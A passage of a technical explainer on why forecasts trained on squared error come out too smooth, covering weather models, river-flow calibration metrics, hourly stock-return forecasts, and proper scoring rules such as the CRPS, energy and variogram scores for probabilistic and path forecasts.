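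Pangu-Weather's activity was similar to the physics model's, even though its maps visibly lacked small features. This is possible because large weather patterns account for most of the variance. If small features make up 1 per cent of the variance, removing them all lowers the forecast's activity by only 0.5 per cent.

A power spectrum can detect this kind of blur. It splits a map into waves of different lengths and adds up the squared amplitudes at each length. The wavenumber is the number of waves that fit around the globe, so wavenumber 80 corresponds to waves about 500 km long. Dividing the forecast's power at each length by the real map's power shows how much of the variation the forecast retains.

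Garg and colleagues calculated these ratios for ten models. One day ahead, the seven models with a squared-error loss had nearly the right power at all but the smallest scales. By day 5 they had lost half their power at wavelengths of about 500 km, and by day 15 they had lost half at about 1,300 km. The three models with other losses kept their fine detail, though one had too much.

Ben Bouallègue and colleagues were surprised that Pangu-Weather's activity hardly fell at longer lead times. This is probably because the model was trained on steps of at most 24 hours, so it averaged over no more than a day's uncertainty at a time. When Subich and colleagues extended GraphCast's training from 6-hour to 72-hour forecasts, smoothing increased at the longer lead times.

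The amount of blur seems close to the amount that minimizes squared error. *Learning to Advect* (2026) reports that GraphCast, Pangu-Weather and a newer model called PARADIS are all near the optimum, where the amplitude ratio equals the correlation at each scale. These models are therefore not much smoother than their skill warrants, but they still make storms too weak. Ben Bouallègue and colleagues found that Pangu-Weather placed tropical cyclones about as accurately as the physics model but clearly underestimated their intensity. Five days ahead, Pangu-Weather had 61 cyclones and the physics model had 86, and almost all of the missing ones were weak.

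### Keeping the fine detail

Subich and colleagues removed the blur by changing the loss. At each scale, leaving aside any error in the average, the squared error is

$$(\sigma_f-\sigma_y)^2 + 2\sigma_f\sigma_y(1-r),$$

where $\sigma_f$ and $\sigma_y$ are now the amplitudes of the forecast and the real map at that scale, and $r$ is their correlation. A model can reduce the second term without learning anything, simply by making $\sigma_f$ smaller. They therefore replaced $\sigma_f\sigma_y$ with the larger of $\sigma_f^2$ and $\sigma_y^2$. With a correlation of 0.5 and a real amplitude of 1, halving the forecast's amplitude lowers the ordinary loss from 1.00 to 0.75 but raises the corrected one from 1.00 to 1.25.

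They retrained GraphCast with this loss, which took 26 days of computing on a single graphics processor, compared with about a year to train a model of this size from scratch. They report that its effective resolution improved from 1,250 km to 160 km, but the two figures measure slightly different things. The first is the wavelength at which the original model's five-day forecasts had lost a quarter of their power. The retrained model's forecasts never clearly lost that much, so the second is the wavelength below which its long forecasts had too much power.

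The retrained model located tropical cyclones as well as the original and no longer weakened them at longer lead times. Subich and colleagues also combined forecasts with different starting times into small ensembles (sets of possible futures). The RMSE of the ensemble average hardly changed, but the CRPS, a score for the whole ensemble, improved by 4.6 per cent for pressure patterns five days ahead. The same amount of extra training improved it by 2.6 per cent with ordinary squared error and by 4.4 per cent with absolute error, so the corrected loss explains only part of that gain. Only the corrected loss kept the fine detail, but it made rainfall forecasts worse at short lead times, probably because rain is patchy and never negative, so waves describe it poorly.

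In *FastNet*, Dunstan, Strickson and colleagues (2025) tested the corrected loss, which sharpens detail, on a separate model at Britain's Met Office and the Alan Turing Institute. It raised the RMSE by only a few per cent. Combined with two other changes to the loss, it gave an RMSE very similar to that of the model with ordinary squared error.

Restoring a forecast's full amplitude should raise the RMSE only slightly when the unpredictable features hold little of the variance. Suppose large patterns make up 99 per cent of the variance and have a correlation of 0.95 with the outcome, while small patterns make up 1 per cent and have a correlation of 0.3. Restoring the full amplitude at both scales raises the RMSE by 3.4 per cent. It also raises the small patterns from 30 per cent of their real amplitude to 100 per cent, which makes the map look very different.

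A forecast map can have a good spectrum and still be poor, because artefacts also add power. FastNet's forecasts contained a faint honeycomb pattern with the same spacing as the model's internal mesh. The pattern grew with lead time and partly made up for the power lost to blurring, so for some variables the spectral error fell while the forecast got worse. A spectrum also doesn't show the location of features, so a map of random waves could match it perfectly.

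Researchers have found other ways to keep the detail:

- **Changing what the loss compares.** *Learning more physically realistic dynamics in machine-learning based weather forecasting* (2025) compares forecasts with ERA5 in a compressed representation of the weather. The model lost an average of only 3.6 per cent of its spectral energy over the forecast period.
- **Ignoring unpredictable detail.** NeuralGCM, the model that Kochkov and colleagues built, combines a physics solver with machine learning. In training, its squared error gradually leaves out the smaller scales as the forecast goes further ahead, while a second term compares the spectra. Its forecasts were sharper than GraphCast's, but still blurrier than ECMWF's physics model.
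- **Training on an ensemble score.** The model produces several forecasts from different random inputs, and the loss is lowest when they differ from each other about as much as they differ from the real weather.

The third approach has worked especially well. Lang, Alexe and colleagues (2024), in *AIFS-CRPS*, trained ECMWF's machine-learning model on a version of the CRPS. The power spectra of its forecasts barely changed with lead time, while the version trained on squared error steadily lost fine detail. For most variables above the surface, the CRPS-trained model beat ECMWF's physics-based ensemble by 5 to 20 per cent on both the CRPS and the RMSE of the ensemble average. A user can take the average for the lowest squared error and a single member for a realistic map, and so has less need to compromise between the two.

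Early versions had the opposite fault. Small errors built up from step to step, and the contour lines on long forecasts became wiggly. Lang and colleagues fixed this by removing fine detail from the previous state before adding the predicted change.

By late 2026, random inputs were also common in models that simulate climate over many years. *Stochastic climate emulation at reduced cost with ACE2.5-ERA5* (2026) reports that the six-hourly version of one such model retained 94 per cent of the real power in small-scale rainfall. Its predecessor, which had no random inputs, lost power at wavelengths of about 1,000 km and below. But squared error is still used in operational forecasting. *AICON* (2026) describes a German model trained with this type of loss. Its forecasts are less active than the physics model's at every height examined, though less blurry than those of similar models.

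### River flow

Hydrologists use models that turn rainfall into river flow, and they calibrate each model by choosing the settings that best reproduce past flows. The usual score is the Nash–Sutcliffe efficiency (NSE), which rescales the mean squared error:

$$\text{NSE} = 1-\frac{\text{MSE}}{\sigma_y^2}$$

The NSE is 1 for a perfect simulation and 0 for a constant equal to the mean flow. For a given river and period, $\sigma_y$ is fixed, so the settings that maximize NSE also minimize MSE. If the simulation has the same mean as the observed flow, a correlation of $r$ and an amplitude ratio of $\alpha$, then $\text{NSE} = 2\alpha r-\alpha^2$, which is again highest when $\alpha=r$.

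To counter this damping, Gupta and colleagues proposed what is now called the Kling–Gupta efficiency (KGE):

$$\text{KGE} = 1-\sqrt{(r-1)^2+(\alpha-1)^2+(\beta-1)^2}$$

Here $\beta$ is the simulated mean flow divided by the actual mean. The formula treats correlation, variability and average flow as three separate targets, each with an ideal value of 1. The next table assumes that the average is right:

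| Correlation | Amplitude ratio | NSE | KGE |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.81 | 0.86 |
| 0.9 | 1.0 | 0.80 | 0.90 |
| 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.49 | 0.58 |
| 0.7 | 1.0 | 0.40 | 0.70 |

At both correlations, the damped simulation has the higher NSE and the full-amplitude simulation has the higher KGE. The two scales aren't interchangeable, because a constant simulation equal to the mean flow has an NSE of 0 but a KGE of −0.41, if we count its undefined correlation as zero.

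Damping matters most for floods. For example, a river might have a mean flow of 10 cubic metres per second and a flood of 150. If simulated flow rises, on average, in a straight line with actual flow and the correlation is 0.7, the settings with the best NSE give an average of 79 for such a flood, and those with the best KGE give 108. Using KGE corrects the overall spread, but not the timing errors of a model that often puts high flows on the wrong days.

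Mizukami, Rakovec and colleagues (2019), in *On the choice of calibration metrics for "high-flow" estimation using hydrologic models*, compared calibration metrics using two models and 492 river basins in the United States. Calibrating to the yearly flood peaks themselves gave the best estimates of those peaks. With NSE, the estimates were more than 20 per cent worse, mainly because the simulated flow varied too little. Hydrologists had often chosen NSE because they believed that squaring the errors would make a model good at high flows. KGE did better than NSE on the peaks and only slightly worse on other measures, particularly when its three terms had unequal weights. Models calibrated to the peaks alone did poorly on other aspects of high flow.

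NSE and KGE can both depend on a handful of days. If a simulation is off by 2 cubic metres per second on 364 days of the year and by 60 on the day of a flood, the flood day accounts for 71 per cent of the total squared error. KGE is also affected because its correlation and standard deviation terms use squared values. Clark, Vogel and colleagues (2021), in *The abuse of popular performance metrics in hydrologic modeling*, found large sampling uncertainty in both scores across many catchments for this reason. A small difference between two models may therefore come from a single flood, and hydrologists should check whether the difference remains when they leave out or resample individual years.

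### Hourly stock returns

Wan and colleagues noticed that large pretrained forecasting models gave nearly flat forecasts of stock returns. They call this "forecast collapse" when the forecasts also rank the shares poorly. To study it, they collected hourly data on 1,000 US shares from 2015 to early 2026. The targets were the hourly return and the hourly change in trading volume, both on a logarithmic scale. They trained a small neural network on data up to late 2022 to predict the next hour for a share from its previous 96 hours, then tested it on later data.

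The amplitude ratio in this study compares the spread across shares within one hour, not the spread of one share over time. A flat forecast therefore gives all 1,000 shares almost the same return. Wan and colleagues calculate the correlation across shares too, because an investor choosing between shares needs to know which will do better. They trained the network with three losses:

| Target | Loss | Correlation | Amplitude ratio | MSE |
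|---|---|---|---|---|
| Returns | Squared error | 0.046 | 0.027 | 0.00043 |
| Returns | Correlation only | 0.124 | 25.3 | 0.42 |
| Returns | Both | 0.126 | 1.84 | 0.0014 |
| Volume | Squared error | 0.530 | 0.391 | 3.19 |
| Volume | Correlation only | 0.550 | 0.233 | 7.08 |
| Volume | Both | 0.538 | 0.391 | 3.18 |

With squared error, the return forecasts varied less than 3 per cent as much as actual returns, while the volume forecasts varied 39 per cent as much as actual changes in volume. The network, the shares and the training were the same, so the difference must come from the targets, and changes in volume are far easier to predict than returns.

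But low predictability explains only part of the flatness. After the best rescaling, the amplitude ratio equals the correlation, so forecasts with a correlation of 0.046 should have varied about 1.7 times as much as they did, though this is approximate because both numbers are averages over many hours. When the network trained on correlation alone, it reached 0.124 with the same inputs. A well-scaled forecast with that correlation would vary between four and five times as much as the flat one.

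Training on squared error only weakly favours forecasts that capture this extra signal. Going from the flat forecast to a well-scaled one with a correlation of 0.124 would lower the MSE by about 1.4 per cent, which is less than the difference of about 3 per cent between repeated runs of the same network.

A second reason is that squared error adds up each share's error separately. Wan and colleagues construct an example with two shares in which the expected squared error is always 1.40, but the average correlation across the shares can be 0.371 or 0.032. The two cases differ in how the forecast for one share relates to the outcome of the other, which squared error doesn't measure. The true conditional mean would still rank the shares as well as the available information allows, so this is a problem only for imperfect models.

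**The survey of training losses.** Squared error isn't the only loss with this gap. Wan and colleagues looked up the losses of 19 pretrained forecasting models, and 15 of them disclose one for forecasting:

| Loss | Number of models | What the model learns |
|---|---|---|
| Squared error or similar | 4 | The mean |
| Quantile loss | 6 | The median and other quantiles |
| Likelihood | 3 | The whole distribution |
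| Cross-entropy | 1 | The whole distribution |
| Flow matching | 1 | The whole distribution |

None of these losses scores several series jointly. Most of the models learn more than a mean, so they can represent the spread of possible returns even when their point forecasts are nearly flat.

Wan and colleagues then ran two pretrained models, TimesFM and Chronos, on the 97 test configurations of the GIFT-Eval benchmark. To estimate how predictable each configuration was, they measured the share of variance that a set of simpler models could explain. In the 65 configurations where this share was at least 30 per cent, the forecasts kept about three quarters of the real amplitude. In the six where it was below 5 per cent, they kept less than 6 per cent. Across all 97, the ratio of forecast to real amplitude had a correlation of 0.87 to 0.88 with the square root of the explained share, which fits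 the theory well. For the stock returns, the simpler models explained only 0.44 per cent of the variance.

These results link flat forecasts to series that are hard to predict, but they don't show that each forecast was as good as it could be. The simpler models may have missed patterns, so a low share of explained variance doesn't prove that a series is unpredictable.

**The combined loss.** Training on correlation alone made the return forecasts 25 times too variable, because multiplying every forecast by the same positive number leaves the correlation unchanged. Wan and colleagues therefore propose a loss called Calibrank:

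$$\text{loss} = \text{MSE} - \lambda \times \text{average hourly correlation}$$

The weight $\lambda$ sets how much the ranking counts. With $\lambda=1$, Calibrank improved the correlation in all twelve of the other networks tested. On average, the correlation rose from 0.062 to 0.123, while the MSE rose by about a third. The choice of network also mattered. With squared error alone, the correlations ranged from about zero to 0.118, so a suitable network can rank shares fairly well without a special loss.

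Calibrank's forecasts look much more like real returns, but their amplitude is far too large for their accuracy. Their correlation with actual returns is 0.126, so squared error would be lowest at an amplitude ratio of 0.126, but their ratio is 1.84. Wan and colleagues treat a ratio near 1 as the target, which makes sense for users who need realistic magnitudes but not for those who need the expected return. The latter could multiply Calibrank's forecasts by about 0.07, which would sharply reduce the MSE without changing the ranking within each hour. Rescaling should also work for the model trained on correlation alone, if its scale is stable over time and the user corrects the average forecast in each hour.

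Even a weak ranking can be useful. For bell-shaped data, forecasts with a correlation of 0.05 predict the right direction 51.6 per cent of the time. Wan and colleagues also simulated a portfolio that bought the shares with high forecasts and bet against the others. Its average hourly return, divided by the standard deviation of those returns, was 0.052 with squared error and 0.170 with a version of Calibrank. The calculation leaves out trading costs, which could be large for a portfolio that changes every hour.

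### Which smoothness was avoidable?

The stock forecasts were smooth mainly because returns are hard to predict. Even the best ranking in the main comparison had a correlation of only 0.126, so about seven eighths of the missing amplitude was unavoidable for a forecast aiming at low squared error. The avoidable part came from weak ranking and some excess damping. Improving the ranking would be the better first step, because stretching a flat forecast adds no information about which share will rise.

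Weather models are different because their blurred maps often leave out information the models contain. A model may predict with fair confidence that a deep storm is coming, but not where it will be. Averaging over the possible positions then makes the storm look weak. The retrained GraphCast recovered the intensity without losing accuracy in the position, so the model already had information that the original loss kept out of its forecasts. This smoothness is well worth fixing for anyone who needs to know how strong a storm will be, since the fix raises RMSE by only a few per cent.

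Smooth forecasts are hardest to justify for river flow. Calibration normally uses rainfall that has already fallen, so the model doesn't have to average over future weather. The mismatch between simulated and observed flow comes from imperfect rainfall measurements and from the model itself, and better data or a better model could raise the correlation. Until then, damping still gives the lowest squared error for daily flow, but an engineer who uses the simulation to decide the height of a flood wall would build it too low. Calibrating with the Kling-Gupta efficiency (KGE) is a simple improvement for that purpose, though it restores the spread without making the model better at predicting which days will flood.

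## Forecasting the distribution instead of one line

An engineer designing a flood wall and a user who wants the smallest daily error need different numbers, and a single-line forecast can give only one of them. A probabilistic forecast gives a distribution of possible values, from which each user can calculate the number they need.

In the eight-hour example, one burst of 50 posts comes at an unknown time, so the forecast for each hour is 10 posts with a probability of 7/8 and 50 posts with a probability of 1/8. This distribution has a mean of 15, a standard deviation of 13.2 and a skewness of 2.27. The forecaster can still publish the flat line at 15, but with the spread and skewness alongside it. By the law of total variance, the stated distributions contain the variance that the means lack.

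The simplest way to get a distribution is to add past errors to a point forecast. Gneiting, Balabdaoui and Raftery (2007), in *Probabilistic forecasts, calibration and sharpness*, did this for the wind speed at a wind farm two hours ahead. They used the latest wind speed as the point forecast and added each of this method's 19 most recent errors to it. Over 5,136 forecasts, the intervals meant to contain 50 and 90 per cent of outcomes contained 50.9 and 89.2 per cent.

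### Calibration and sharpness

These percentages are a test of whether the forecasts are calibrated, meaning that the outcomes are statistically consistent with the forecast distributions. Sharpness is how concentrated the distributions are, so it depends only on the forecasts. Gneiting and colleagues recommend the sharpest forecasts that are still calibrated.

They simulated 10,000 outcomes to show why both matter. At each step, a number $m$ comes from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1, and the outcome comes from a normal distribution with mean $m$ and variance 1. An ideal forecaster knows $m$ and forecasts the outcome's true distribution. A "climatological" forecaster ignores $m$ and always forecasts the long-run distribution, which has mean 0 and variance 2. The two forecasters' 90 per cent intervals contained 90.0 and 90.7 per cent of the outcomes, so both are calibrated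 in this sense. But the ideal forecaster's intervals were much narrower, with a width of 3.29 compared with 4.65.

Marginal calibration is a weaker requirement, met whenever the average of all the forecast distributions matches the overall distribution of the outcomes. It is the probabilistic version of requiring a forecast line to have the same spread and skewness as the data, and it has the same weakness, because it ignores which forecast belongs to which outcome. The climatological forecaster meets it without using any current information. So does a forecaster who always gets the sign of $m$ wrong. That forecaster's distributions are as sharp as the ideal ones, but only about 54 per cent of outcomes would fall within their 90 per cent intervals.

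### A score for a distribution

The continuous ranked probability score (CRPS) combines calibration and sharpness in one number. For a forecast distribution $F$ and an outcome $y$,

$$\text{CRPS}(F,y) = E|X-y| - \tfrac{1}{2}E|X-X'|,$$

where $X$ and $X'$ are independent random draws from $F$. The first term is the average distance from the draws to the outcome. The second gives back half the average distance between two draws, without which the forecaster would do best to put all the probability on the median. Lower scores are better.

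In the eight-hour example, two draws from the forecast differ by 40 with a probability of $2\times\frac{1}{8}\times\frac{7}{8}$, so half their average distance is 4.375. Subtracting this from the forecast's average distance to the outcome gives a CRPS of $5 - 4.375 = 0.625$ in a quiet hour and $35 - 4.375 = 30.625$ in the burst hour.

| Forecast for every hour | Quiet hour | Burst hour | Average over eight hours |
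|---|---|---|---|
| 10 or 50, with probabilities 7/8 and 1/8 | 0.63 | 30.63 | 4.38 |
| Always 10 | 0 | 40 | 5.00 |
| Always 15 | 5 | 35 | 8.75 |

A point forecast is a distribution with all its probability on one value. Two draws from it are always equal, so the second term of the CRPS is zero and the CRPS is just the absolute error. The last two rows are therefore MAEs, and lines and distributions can be compared on one scale. Even the line with the lowest MAE scores worse than the distribution here.

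The CRPS is a strictly proper scoring rule, so forecasters get the best expected score only by reporting the distribution they believe. In the simulation by Gneiting and colleagues, the ideal forecaster had an average CRPS of 0.56 and the climatological forecaster had 0.78. The forecaster with the wrong sign has an expected CRPS of 1.39.

There is also a score that uses skewness explicitly. *Proper Scoring Rules for Multivariate Probabilistic Forecasts based on Aggregation and Transformation* describes the error-spread score, which takes the forecast's mean $\mu$, standard deviation $\sigma$ and skewness $\gamma$:

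$$\text{ESS} = \left(\sigma^2-(\mu-y)^2-(\mu-y)\,\sigma\gamma\right)^2$$

With the correct mean of 15, standard deviation of 13.2 and skewness of 2.27, this score is zero in both the quiet hours and the burst hour. If the forecaster keeps the mean and standard deviation but gives a skewness of zero, the score averages 157,500. The score is proper but not strictly proper, because it depends only on these three properties of the forecast.

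### A skewed forecast reduced to one line

da Silva, Parlikar and colleagues (2026), in *Post-processing Probabilistic Forecasts of the Solar Wind by Data Mining Similar Scenarios*, built skewed distributions around an existing point forecast of how fast the solar wind reaches Earth. Their method works as follows:

1. Describe the current situation by the last 12 hours of observations, the model's predictions for the same hours, and its predictions up to the target time.
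2. Find the 275 most similar situations in an 11-year record.
3. Add the model's errors in those situations to its current prediction.
4. Fit a skew normal distribution to the results, giving more weight to the closest matches.

A skew normal distribution is a bell curve with an extra parameter that lengthens one tail. This suits the solar wind because a prediction that is already very slow is more likely to be too low than too high. With a location of 500 km/s, a scale of 100 and a shape parameter of 5, the distribution has a mean of 578, a median of 567, a standard deviation of 62 and a skewness of 0.85. The skewness of a skew normal can't exceed about 1, so it would be a poor choice for hourly posts with rare bursts.

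For forecasts three days ahead, the intervals that should have contained 25, 50 and 75 per cent of the observations contained 25.8, 50.3 and 74.3 per cent. Averaged over all percentages, coverage was off by 0.6 percentage points, compared with 4.1 for a normal distribution of constant width around the original prediction. The 0.6-point error would probably be a little larger on new data, because da Silva and colleagues chose the number of matches and the 12-hour window using the same measure on the same record.

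They then reduced each distribution to a single number:

| RMSE in km/s | 1 day ahead | 3 days ahead | 7 days ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original prediction | 104.69 | 103.49 | 114.67 |
| Mean of the distribution | 71.47 | 87.26 | 99.61 |
| Median of the distribution | 72.18 | 88.17 | 100.27 |

The mean has a slightly lower RMSE than the median at every horizon, as expected under squared error. Da Silva and colleagues attribute the large improvement over the original prediction to the correction of its systematic errors. But the mean alone omits the forecast's stated uncertainty, which grew when a fast stream was due and shrank afterwards. Two days with the same mean can therefore have very different risks of an extreme speed.

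### Why hourly scores miss the shape of a path

A separate distribution for each hour does not settle what the whole path looks like. Here are three ways to draw eight-hour paths, all of which give each hour a 7/8 chance of 10 posts and a 1/8 chance of 50:

- **One burst:** exactly one hour, chosen at random, has 50 posts.
- **Independent hours:** each hour has its own 1/8 chance of 50 posts, whatever happens in the others.
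- **Constant level:** all eight hours have 10 posts, or all eight have 50.

The one-burst paths each have a standard deviation of 13.2, while the constant ones are flat. The average hourly CRPS is still 4.38 for all three, because the formula uses only the distribution for each hour. Any other score that treats the steps separately would also be equal for all three. *Foundation Model Forecasts* (2025) warns that a forecast can be perfectly calibrated at every step and still fail at tasks that depend on the path, such as predicting whether a series will cross a threshold.

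Xu (2026), in *Evaluating Generative Time-Series Models on Data with Point Masses*, based a test on this limitation, using series with many exact zeros, such as rainfall. At each time step, Xu shuffled the values among a model's sampled paths, so each step kept the same set of values but the paths became random combinations of them. The CRPS stayed exactly the same, but for one generative model of rainfall, the error in the lengths of dry spells rose from 0.33 to 1.12.

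The shuffled paths are also a useful baseline. If a model's original paths are no better than its shuffled ones, the connections it learned between time steps don't improve its forecasts on the chosen measure. For sales of car parts, the shuffled paths had a lower error than the original ones, 0.28 compared with 0.37.

Models can also rank differently on the two kinds of measure. On Uber ride data, the generative model had a CRPS of 3.10, much better than the 8.79 for a simpler model that first predicts whether each value is zero. But the simpler model had a smaller error in the lengths of runs of zeros, 0.08 compared with 0.24.

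### Energy score and variogram score

The energy score extends the CRPS to whole paths. It replaces the difference between two numbers with the straight-line distance between two paths, written $\lVert\cdot\rVert$:

$$\text{ES}(F,y) = E\lVert X-y\rVert - \tfrac{1}{2}E\lVert X-X'\rVert$$

The energy score is strictly proper, so in theory any error in the path distribution worsens the expected score, but in practice the effect can be tiny. *Proper Scoring Rules for Multivariate Probabilistic Forecasts based on Aggregation and Transformation* reviews studies in which the energy score was more sensitive to errors in the mean than to errors in the variance or in the dependence between steps. The score also became worse at distinguishing between forecasts as the number of steps grew.

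The variogram score looks at the differences between pairs of steps. *Efficiently Generating Correlated Sample Paths from Multi-step Time Series Foundation Models* (2025) uses this version, alongside the CRPS:

$$\text{VS}(F,y) = \sum_{i=1}^{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n}\left(|y_i-y_j|^{0.5}-E|X_i-X_j|^{0.5}\right)^2$$

Adding 1,000 posts to every hour of every path leaves this score unchanged, so it needs to be used with another score that measures errors in the level. It also compares only two steps at a time.

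If the true burst comes in the fourth hour, as in the opening example, the three sets of paths score as follows:

| Sampled paths | Hourly CRPS | Energy score | Variogram score |
|---|---|---|---|
| One burst | 4.38 | 24.7 | 420 |
| Independent hours | 4.38 | 26.4 | 422 |
| Constant level | 4.38 | 35.9 | 560 |

Both path scores clearly penalise the constant paths. But the variogram score is only half a per cent worse for paths with independent hours than for paths with exactly one burst, although 34 per cent of the independent paths contain no burst. The variogram score compares two hours at a time, so it barely captures whether the whole window has exactly one burst. The energy score separates the two somewhat better, with a difference of 7 per cent.

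The variogram score can be much more sensitive than the energy score to smoother kinds of dependence. In *Interweaving Marginals into Multivariate Sample Paths*, Choi, Jang and colleagues (2026) took the forecasts of three pretrained models on 14 tasks. They kept the sampled values at each step and changed only how those values were joined into paths. With 100 paths, linking neighbouring steps so that high values tended to follow high values improved the variogram score across time by 21.6 per cent over independent steps, but improved the energy score by only 2.7 per cent.

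A single number, estimated from past data, set how quickly the correlation between steps faded with time, and a fixed high value worked nearly as well. Because the links were so simple, a large gain in the variogram score over forecasts with independent steps is a modest achievement.

### Scoring the volatility and skewness of sampled paths

A forecaster who cares about volatility and skewness can score them directly:

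1. Draw many sampled paths from the same forecast origin.
2. Calculate the standard deviation, the skewness and the maximum of each path over the window.
3. Calculate the same three numbers for the observed series.
4. Use the CRPS to compare each observed number with its distribution across the paths.

For $K$ paths with standard deviations $s_1,\dots,s_K$ and an observed standard deviation $s$, the score is

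$$\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}|s_k-s| - \frac{1}{2K^2}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\sum_{l=1}^{K}|s_k-s_l|.$$

With only one path, the second term is zero and the first is the volatility error (VE). The score for skewness likewise becomes the skewness error (SkE). Both errors are special cases of these scores in which the forecaster claims to be certain about the path.

This certainty caused one of VE's faults. In the earlier example with 60 per cent quiet weeks (standard deviation 5) and 40 per cent burst weeks (standard deviation 50), always predicting a quiet week gave the lowest expected VE, 18. Now suppose a forecaster issues five paths with standard deviations of 5, 5, 5, 50 and 50:

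- **In a quiet week,** the average distance to the outcome is $(0+0+0+45+45)/5 = 18$. Half the average distance between paths is 10.8, so the score is 7.2.
- **In a burst week,** the average distance is 27 and the score is 16.2.
- **On average,** the score is $0.6\times7.2+0.4\times16.2 = 10.8$.

A forecaster whose paths are all quiet still gets 18. Stating the true chance of a burst is now the best strategy.

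This works for almost any summary of a path. *Proper Scoring Rules for Multivariate Probabilistic Forecasts based on Aggregation and Transformation* proves that applying the same transformation to the sampled paths and the outcome, then comparing the results with a proper score, gives a combined score that is also proper. Its examples include the variance, the maximum and the skewness over part of the data. The score is proper even though sample skewness is biased downward, because the summary does not have to be an unbiased estimator.

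Applied to the three sets of eight-hour paths, the method separates them much better than the variogram score did. The table counts the skewness of a constant path as zero, since it is otherwise undefined:

| Sampled paths | CRPS of standard deviation | CRPS of skewness | CRPS of maximum |
|---|---|---|---|
| One burst | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Independent hours | 1.86 | 0.58 | 4.72 |
| Constant level | 13.2 | 2.27 | 30.6 |

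The scores in the first row are zero because every possible path has the same standard deviation, skewness and maximum. A forecaster who always put the burst in the last hour would also score zero on all three, so these scores should be reported with the hourly CRPS, which would be 10 for that forecaster instead of 4.38.

Averaging the paths before calculating the standard deviation gives a very different answer from calculating it for each path, because averaging flattens bursts that occur at different times. The standard deviation of the average is typically about 4.2 for ten one-burst paths and about 1.3 for a hundred. With more paths, the average approaches the flat line at 15, although every path reaches 50. The average still gives the lowest squared error, and a user can calculate both it and the path summaries from the same paths, as with the ensemble-trained weather models.

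Using $K$ paths makes a perfect model's expected score worse by a fraction $1/K$, or 10 per cent for ten paths and 1 per cent for a hundred, so all models in a comparison should use the same number of paths. The number of windows is a more serious limit, because a week of hourly data gives 168 outcomes for the hourly CRPS but only one observed standard deviation. A useful comparison therefore needs many weeks.

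### How much do distributional scores add in practice?

Two studies of economic and financial data report distributional scores alongside RMSE or MSE. Both score the distribution at each horizon separately, so they test the forecasts' stated uncertainty but not the shape of whole paths.

Ferreira, Mumtaz and Skoblar (2025), in *Stochastic Volatility-in-mean VARs with Time-Varying Skewness*, forecast output (GNP), prices (the GNP deflator) and the gap between corporate and government bond yields. Their model lets the volatility and skewness of economic shocks change over time and affect the economy. They compared it with a version that has changing volatility but no skewness, using quarterly forecasts from 1975 onwards. A ratio below 1 in the table means the model with skewness did better. The CRPS here gives extra weight to both tails of the distribution.

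| US series | RMSE ratio, 1 quarter ahead | RMSE ratio, 8 quarters ahead | CRPS ratio, 1 quarter ahead | CRPS ratio, 8 quarters ahead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Output | 1.011 | 0.964 | 1.031 | 1.090 |
| Prices | 0.962 | 0.980 | 0.819 | 0.892 |
| Yield gap | 1.000 | 1.035 | 0.843 | 0.950 |

The clearest case is the yield gap one quarter ahead, where the models with and without skewness have the same RMSE, but adding skewness lowers the CRPS by 16 per cent. For output eight quarters ahead, the model with skewness has a lower RMSE but a higher CRPS, so adding skewness does not always improve the forecast distribution.

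Ferreira and colleagues also tested a version in which skewness changes over time but neither it nor volatility affects the other variables. For US prices, the full model's RMSE was 3 to 8 per cent higher than this version's, but its CRPS was 3 to 14 per cent lower, so the two scores favoured different models. In the British data, however, RMSE sometimes showed a clearer difference between models than CRPS did. For output, the full model's RMSE was 8 to 15 per cent lower than that of the model without skewness, while its CRPS ranged from 7 per cent lower to 6 per cent higher.

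They also report log scores. A log score is the logarithm of the density that a forecast gave to the actual outcome, so higher is better. With extra weight on the tails, skewness improved the log score for US prices by only 0.3 to 1.3 per cent. For US output, the model with skewness did far worse in total, but 99 per cent of the shortfall came from the Covid quarters of 2020 and early 2021. A single very unlikely outcome can lower the total log score enough to outweigh decades of ordinary ones.

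The same problem appears in a study of bursts in the stock market. Ataei, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Two Faces of Financial Chaos*, forecast a monthly index of how much the returns of the 1,000 largest US stocks differ from one another. This index sometimes jumps and then falls back gradually. Their standard of comparison is the HAR model, which predicts next month from the latest value and from averages over the last 3 and 12 months. They tried three kinds of random shock around its predictions: normal ones, symmetric ones with fat tails, and ones that include upward bursts. The table covers 252 months from 2005 to 2025:

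| Shocks in the HAR model | MSE | CRPS | Log score | Log score without March 2020 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 0.101 | 0.172 | −0.320 | −0.215 |
| Symmetric, fat tails | 0.101 | 0.171 | −0.253 | −0.214 |
| Upward bursts | 0.101 | 0.169 | −0.231 | −0.197 |

The two models' point forecasts have the same MSE to three decimal places, but their log scores differ. On average (geometric mean), the burst model gave the actual outcomes a density about 9 per cent higher than the normal model did. About four fifths of that gain came from March 2020, when the pandemic hit the markets and the burst model's density at the outcome was more than 50 million times the normal model's. Without that month, the advantage is about 2 per cent.

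Most of the gain also came from the fat tails rather than the skewness. The symmetric model achieved three quarters of it, nearly all in March 2020. The bursts added a smaller gain, but it was spread over the whole period, and Ataei and colleagues attribute it to the skewness that the symmetric model leaves out. The CRPS, which is less sensitive to extreme outcomes, was only 2 per cent lower with bursts than with normal shocks.

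None of the 18 models compared was clearly better than the plain HAR model by the usual statistical tests, for either point or distribution forecasts. March 2020 is the kind of month that matters for predicting bursts, so leaving it out would be wrong too. But it is a single event, so it can't show whether the burst model would give the next burst a realistic probability.
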